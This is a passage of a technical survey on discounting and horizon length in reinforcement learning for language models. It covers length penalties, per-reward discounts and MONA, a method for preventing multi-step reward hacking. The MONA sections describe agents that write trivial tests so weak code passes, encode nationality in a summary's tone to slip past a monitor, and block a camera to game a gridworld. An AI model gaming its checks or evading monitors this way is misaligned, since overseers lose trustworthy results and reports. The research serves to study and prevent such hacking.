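| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

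Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH, where each result is an average over three training runs. The large gains on AMC 2023 are less impressive than they look, because the test has only 40 questions, so a ten-point gain is only four more correct answers.

These responses were also fairly short to begin with. Models trained specifically for reasoning often write 5,000 to 12,000 tokens on such tests, and the experiments don't show whether a discount is as harmless at that length.

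Ayoub and colleagues recommend choosing γ by bisection, lowering it until training accuracy begins to drop below that of an undiscounted run and then raising it again. Each trial requires a full training run. They reported the setting with the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run. Equal accuracy is therefore partly a result of this selection, although the test questions were separate from the training questions. In a further experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy.

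*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* suggests training one model with several discounts, each tied to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible". Users could then choose the trade-off themselves.

### Length penalties

Many developers instead subtract a length penalty from the reward. Ayoub and colleagues argue that a small penalty per token is equivalent to a discount near 1, but this holds only if the penalty applies just to correct answers. A penalty on every answer is a step cost, so it can make the model give up on hard questions. Fatemi and colleagues write that no single penalty suits questions that need very different amounts of reasoning.

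*Learning When to Stop* (2025) avoids the first problem by penalising only correct answers for length, comparing each with the other correct answers to the same question. Its model reasons in internal vectors instead of written words, but the reward works the same way. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a large penalty for easy questions and a small one for hard questions. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trains for accuracy, letting answers grow longer, and rewards brevity only in a second stage.

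A reward that penalises length only in correct answers can still favour a much less accurate model. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward of H − T + 1 for a model that first reaches a correct solution at token T, where H is the token limit. With a limit of 1,000, a model that succeeds at token 900 every time receives 101, while one that succeeds at token 100 only 20% of the time receives 180 on average.

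Wachi and colleagues found that training worked best with a token limit 1.5 to 2 times the average number of tokens the model needed to reach a correct solution. As the model learns to solve problems in fewer tokens, the same limit becomes looser.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reward brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones. In their main setting, a correct answer earns 2 if it is very short and 1 near the token limit. A wrong answer costs 10 if it is very short and almost nothing near the limit, while hitting the limit costs 10. A quick guess is then worth more than zero only if it has a better than 83% chance of being right, so an unsure model has a reason to keep thinking. (Their printed formula swaps the rewards for short and long answers, so anyone who copies it should check which end is which.)

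This reward kept response lengths stable. With a plain reward for correctness, two models had written longer and longer answers until they reached the length limit and accuracy fell. But after enough training, the model learned to exploit the new reward by repeating itself on hard questions. Yeo and colleagues countered this with a small penalty for every token in a repeated passage.

### Separate discounts for separate rewards

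The repetition penalty falls on the repeated tokens themselves, so a low discount keeps the blame close to them. The reward for a correct answer comes only at the end and needs a higher discount. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed PPO's advantage formula so that each reward has its own discount, and tested several combinations:

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
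|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Discounting the repetition penalty slightly helped on three of the four tests. Discounting the reward for correctness did much more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model scored lower on every test than it had before reinforcement learning.

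With a lower discount factor for the correctness reward, the model also wrote "alternatively" more often and quickly dropped approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that only the last tokens before a correct answer received enough credit, so useful early steps looked worthless.

### Where in the answer the discount falls

Ayoub and colleagues give every token of an answer the same discounted credit. Yeo and colleagues discount back from the end, so early tokens get less credit than late ones. It is also possible to weight tokens by their distance from the start, so that late tokens get less. With γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1, the credit is as follows:

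| Method | First of 100 tokens | Last of 100 | First of 1,000 tokens | Last of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for all tokens | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Discounted back from the end | 0.91 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Weighted from the start | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.37 |

Giving all tokens the same credit follows the exact gradient of the discounted reward. In an answer of T tokens, token t gets a factor of γ^(T−t) for its distance from the end and γ^(t−1) for its distance from the start. The product is γ^(T−1), which is the same for every token.

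Discounting back from the end leaves out the second factor, but it still gives the opening of a short answer more credit than the opening of a long one. The model can therefore learn to begin in ways that lead to short answers. Weighting from the start gives the first token full credit whether the answer is short or long. It mostly reduces what the model learns about its later tokens, and doesn't make a short correct answer more valuable than a long one.

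Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, weight tokens from the start in this way, but the weight falls faster where the model is unsure. If Hₛ is the model's uncertainty at token s, on a scale from 0 to 1, token t gets the weight

exp[−α(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₜ)]

With α = 0.5 and an average uncertainty of 0.02, the weight falls to 0.14 after 200 tokens. One variant applies the weights only to answers that score below their group's average, so successful answers keep full credit throughout.

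The evidence is mixed on the main aim, which was to make training more stable. With the selective variant, rewards varied much less during training than with ordinary GRPO for a model with 3 billion parameters, but more for one with 1.5 billion. (The results list the same variance for ordinary GRPO at both sizes, which may be a copying error.) On GSM8K, the larger model ended at 84.6%, the same as with ordinary GRPO. It had also scored 84.6% before training, although Chawla and colleagues list 83.1% because they subtracted 1.5 points to allow for differences in prompt format. The smaller model reached 68.6%, against 66.0% with GRPO, but each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

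### How λ affects length

PPO can also shorten answers without any discount, through the λ in generalized advantage estimation. Fatemi and colleagues consider a critic whose predictions barely change along an answer. The only large prediction error then comes at the end. If its size is R, the advantages of a long answer add up to about R/(1 − λ). PPO averages over the T tokens, which gives

R / [T(1 − λ)]

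At λ = 0.95, this average is 0.2R for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.02R for one of 1,000. Training therefore reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This should lead a model to write less on questions it can solve and more on those it can't. At λ = 1, the average is R at any length.

The argument depends on the critic's prediction staying nearly constant throughout the answer. If the prediction changed steadily by 0.0001R per token over a 10,000-token answer, that change would be as large as the whole effect.

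In one experiment, Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four problems it could never solve, and its answers did get longer. They then trained two models on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve:

| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
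| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Accuracy fell in all six comparisons on mathematics, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that accuracy was preserved, but the slight rise in average accuracy came entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For many uses, answers about half as long would be worth the loss of accuracy on mathematics. λ alone can't explain the shortening, because GRPO, which has no λ, also shortened answers to problems that the model could sometimes solve.

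They recommend λ over a discount because a discount makes the critic's predictions change at every step and shortens the horizon. The first objection doesn't apply to Ayoub and colleagues, whose method has no critic. The drawback of λ is that no theorem guarantees that accuracy comes first, because λ isn't part of the objective. Fatemi and colleagues consider a λ below 1 critical for reliable training, while Yeo and colleagues found that 1 worked well, though they did little tuning.

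### Discounting by segment

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, discount long segments of reasoning more than short ones. They cut each answer into 8 or 16 segments, at points where the model is unsure what to write next. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately several times and use the share of correct answers as the potential Φ. The credit for a segment is

A = R + 0.3[γₖΦ(after) − Φ(before)]

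where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The discount γₖ falls from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for a long one.

If a long segment raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75, the term in brackets is 0.175 instead of 0.25. If the segment leaves the potential unchanged, the term is −0.05 at a potential of 0.5 and −0.1 at a potential of 1. The penalty for padding is therefore largest when the model can already answer correctly.

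When the discount changes with length, the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer holds. Ai and colleagues prove instead that a correct answer always receives a higher total reward than a wrong one. This guarantee is weaker because a faster but less accurate policy can still have a higher average reward.

They compared SHAPE with GRPO and with MRT, a method that uses the same kind of potential but ignores length. The table shows average accuracy and response length over five mathematics tests:

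| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens with all three models. But MRT achieved more than half of the token savings without any length discount, so giving credit for progress may account for much of the benefit. Estimating the potentials added about 17% to the computing resources needed to train the smallest model.

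When Ai and colleagues lowered the minimum discount from 0.9 to 0.7, answers became about another quarter shorter, but accuracy collapsed because the model stopped reasoning too early. To explain this, they give the example of a segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1. The segment earns a positive bonus only if γₖ is above 0.875, so at 0.7 the model loses reward for finishing the solution. This is a plausible cause, but contrary to their claim, it doesn't make collapse inevitable, since they report no collapse with a minimum of 0.8, which is also below 0.875.

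### Discounting by turn

Agents that use tools work in turns, each of which can contain thousands of tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a search agent that takes an average of 23 steps per task. If a run of T steps ends with a correct answer, step i earns

r · γ^(T−i)

At γ = 0.95, the first step would earn 0.63r in a 10-step run and 0.38r in a 20-step run, while the last step would earn r in both. Moonshot AI introduced the discount to encourage shorter searches but reports no comparison without it, so the discount's effect is unclear.

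A discount over turns can also serve a different purpose. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips and to improve them over several turns. A correct program scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version, and an incorrect one scores 0. Each turn earns its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. At γ = 0.4, if a failed program leads to a correct one at half speed and then to one at double speed, the turns earn

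- turn 1: 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.69
- turn 2: 0.8 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.72
- turn 3: 2.3

so the failed attempt gets some credit for what followed.

This objective differs from the evaluation, which counts only the fastest correct program. Two correct programs at normal speed give the first turn a return of 1.3 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.82. A failure followed by a correct program at double speed gives it only 0.92, although this second run scores higher in the evaluation. Baronio and colleagues also tried using the largest discounted score instead of the sum, which with γ = 0.8 would rank the second run higher. But the sum with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns. The trained model's programs ran at a mean of 1.10 times the speed of the standard version, against 0.85 for a model trained on single turns, and both models solved 82% of the tasks.

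A turn discount does not penalize the tokens within a turn, so an agent can use fewer turns by writing more in each. When Baronio and colleagues tried a separate length penalty, it made the model worse.

### Signs of too much pressure

Developers can't tell from the discounted reward whether the discount is too strong, because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. At γ = 0.9998, a model that goes from 90% accuracy with 1,000 tokens to 80% with 200 raises its average reward from 0.74 to 0.77. Developers should therefore plot accuracy and length separately, with easy and hard questions split out, because an overall average can hide that the model no longer reasons long enough to solve the hard ones.

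If the model starts dropping tags or shortening numbers in its answers, this is an early warning that the discount probably covers tokens it should exclude. If the model changes approach more often within an answer, this suggests that early steps get too little credit.

A sudden drop in the length of the shortest responses can mean that the model has started to guess, but it can also have a cause unrelated to the discount. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with undiscounted GRPO on problems it never solved, and its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All rewards in a group were equal, so the advantages were zero and only the penalty for moving away from the reference model remained. They suspect that short answers reduce this penalty. Before changing γ, a developer should check how many groups contain only wrong answers.

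If the discount caused the collapse, raising γ may not reverse it. A model that no longer writes long solutions produces no long correct answers to reward, so training may have to resume from an earlier checkpoint with a γ closer to 1.

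## Training an agent to be short-sighted on purpose

Most of the methods so far shorten an agent's horizon to make learning easier, then try to restore the lost foresight. But sometimes a designer wants the agent to stay short-sighted. If training leaves out the later consequences of an action, the agent gets no reward for setting up a trick that would work only several steps later.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call a hack multi-step if it depends on at least two steps that would not achieve it separately. For example, an agent might weaken the test that will judge its work, then hand in poor work. Developers usually deal with hacks by noticing them and changing the reward, but this stops working once agents find strategies that people can't recognise as bad.

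Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains each action only on

r + approval

where r is the reward for that step and the approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. In code, MONA cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs an ordinary learning algorithm. Weakening the test then pays only if the overseer approves of the weak test. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no training incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by misleading the overseer.

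### Approval as a value guess

An agent trained with MONA is about as far-sighted as its approver. MONA has the same form as HuRL with a training discount of 0, with approval in place of the guess of future value, so perfect approval again gives the optimal policy. If the approval equals the value of following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

In the two-path task, correct approval makes the agent go right. If the overseer values the rest of the right path at 0.9 instead of 2, right scores 0.9 and left still scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the agent goes left. As with a wrong guess in HuRL, more training won't correct this.

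### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments that allow a multi-step hack. They used the same rewards for both methods in the two language-model tasks.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a Python problem and then a program, which earns a reward for the share of those tests it passes. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Training used 649 problems, with ten random seeds per method.

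After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agents earned high training rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents earned lower training rewards but wrote better programs.

MONA doesn't penalize the first half of the hack, since ten copies of a correct test still get full marks. It only removes the later benefit of having easier tests. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce the hack, but not how often it would with a normal prompt.

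In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that uses only cash flow can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises summaries that refer to nationality.

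Ordinary agents scored above 0.4, yet the monitor almost never flagged a problem. They had learned to describe similar finances favourably for Welsh applicants and unfavourably for English ones. When the researchers switched only the nationality, these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and their scores changed little after the switch.

The researchers once reversed the monitor by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. Ordinary agents still hid nationality in the tone of the summary, so the penalty did not cause the hiding. The researchers suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

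The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so a hack that takes 30 extra steps still gains it 0.7. The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended.

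*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO. Ordinary agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out always using it.

With a simpler algorithm, the researchers varied the horizon and added noise to the approval. Longer horizons made hacking more likely, but with noisier approval the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The step cost is part of the reason, since a wasted move lowers the ideal value by only 0.01 or 0.02, and even modest noise can hide which move is best. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead without hacking. In a real task, though, the designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

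### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

The overseer has to predict whether an action will help, without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test what happens when approval depends on the outcome instead. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The hack returned because agents learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model.

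They rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Misses plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May foresee a high score without saying that it comes from a hack |
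| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the real task | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, but leave it to others to test the ranking.

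Heath began such tests in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The second classifier also needs examples labelled as hacks, while MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacks. Heath took the contrast between 91.5% and 0% from the released data, so it has not been independently reproduced.

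### Costs and limits of MONA

MONA gives an agent no incentive to learn plans whose value its overseer can't see, even though some of those plans are good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. MONA becomes more attractive when even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them.

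MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, for example, the agent could read the tests and write a program that lists the expected outputs. A single step can also leave room for a good deal of planning, since each answer in the two language-model tasks could run to 4,096 tokens. The designer therefore has to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable agent.

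### Reward from human trainers

Researchers used short horizons in experiments with human feedback long before MONA. In these experiments, a person watches an agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone noticed that earlier systems of this kind had used unusually low discount factors, and investigated why.

People tend to praise more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, even when the agent was doing badly. This becomes a problem if reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose an agent next to the goal gets 1 for entering it, or an average of 0.5 per step for walking in a circle. Circling forever is worth

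0.5/(1−γ)

which is more than 1 at any discount above 0.5. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

The researchers first took 19 models of human reward from an earlier experiment with Mountain Car and trained agents on them at 15 discount factors. Agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 models at a discount factor of 1, and with 18 of them at 0.99. The agents trained at 1 never reached the goal, but they collected more predicted human reward than those trained at 0. However, the people whose rewards were modeled had trained agents that used a discount factor of 0, and may have adapted their feedback to it.

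A second experiment avoided this problem. Forty-two people each trained an agent in a 30-state maze at one of five discounts, and success fell steadily as the discount rose. Of the 42 reward models they produced, 35 contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished.

A high discount can also work if the task continues past the goal. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested a later version of the maze that sent the agent back to the start after it reached the goal and let it count the rewards that followed. Reaching the goal no longer stopped the praise, and a discount of 0.99 worked about as well as lower ones.

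The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount of 0.99 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did at 0.9, and none did at lower discounts. A short-sighted agent learns which actions its trainer likes, so it has learned little that helps when those actions stop working. But the success at 0.99 depended on a planner that constantly updated all 30 states. A planner that concentrated on nearby states, as it would have to in a large task, did much worse.

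### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Many developers now collect comparisons instead of key presses. People watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to give the preferred clips higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, question whether the result is a reward function.

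In their example, two clips each contain two steps with a reward of −1. In one, the agent heads straight for the goal, while in the other it makes choices that reduce its later reward by 4. Both clips total −2, but most people would prefer the first. If people judge choices by how far they fall short of the best ones, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage of each action.

In the undiscounted two-path task, these advantages are 0 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 afterwards. They are already in the normal form that reward balancing aims for, so an agent that treats them as rewards goes right at any discount factor, including 0.

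However, errors in learned advantages can make a high discount harmful. When both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step doesn't affect which clip scores higher, so the comparisons can't determine the correct constant. If the learned numbers are all 0.1 too high, an agent with a discount of 0.99 can earn 10 by going in circles forever. If they are too low, the agent may rush towards any ending. At a discount of 0, the constant has no effect.

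Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 75 runs, taking the action with the highest learned number scored differently from planning ahead with those numbers. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which method would do better from two facts: whether the optimal policy under the true rewards ends the episode, and whether the best loop had a positive total under the learned numbers. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each episode reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The experiment simulated preferences on the assumption that people judge by advantages, and did not test whether they do.

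The same question arises with chatbots. Developers often learn a reward from comparisons of single responses, then train the model to maximise the reward of each response separately, which amounts to a discount of 0 between turns. Knox and colleagues find this choice hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, but it makes sense if the function is an advantage. This training also resembles MONA, because any foresight about later turns must come from the people who compare the responses.

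### Does short-sighted training give short-sighted behaviour?

A discount of 0 does not make an agent harmless. The exact transfer between discounts shows that, with the right rewards, an agent that considers only the next reward can follow any plan that is optimal over a long horizon. If an overseer gives high approval to the first step of a harmful plan, the agent will learn to take it.

Approval still has an advantage over an ordinary reward. An agent can exploit a flaw in an ordinary reward through any sequence of actions it finds, including sequences nobody has thought about, whereas exploiting approval requires someone to misjudge the individual steps. Small errors are therefore less likely to lead to a disaster, unless the agent can persuade its overseer to approve, which a very capable agent might be able to do.

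Training on single steps also doesn't prevent a model from thinking ahead. A language model may have picked up long-term goals elsewhere, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. In their experiment with a reversed monitor, the model kept avoiding any mention of nationality, a mild example of an old habit persisting under a new reward. But the agent in Camera Dropbox unlearned its hack, so the method can sometimes remove an existing habit, at least in a small network.

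There is also no proof that a short horizon rules out hacks that take many steps. An agent may take the first step of one because that step happens to earn a high reward, and then be in a position to complete the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning.

Long-run incentives can also come from how developers run training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change their own future inputs, such as a recommender that alters its users' tastes. They found that adding meta-learning, where an outer process adjusts how the system learns, can reveal an incentive to cause such changes. Both meta-learning and Q-learning sometimes failed the researchers' tests for this behaviour, but passed with the remedy they proposed.

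Suppose action A earns 1 and action B earns 0.9, but taking B adds 0.5 to the next reward. An agent with a discount of 0 should always choose A. But over ten steps, an agent that always chooses A earns 10, while one that always chooses B earns 13.5. A developer who trains many agents and keeps those with the highest totals will therefore keep the ones that choose B, even though no individual update rewarded them for looking ahead.

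This can happen without any selection between agents. Suppose a learner keeps one average reward per action, ignores its previous actions, and tends to repeat the same action for long periods. Its averages will be close to 1 for A and 1.4 for B, so it will come to prefer B.

A developer who uses MONA but picks the final model by its total reward over whole episodes runs the same risk. In the example, A is better by 0.1 each time when both actions are compared from the same starting points, which neither agent has influenced.
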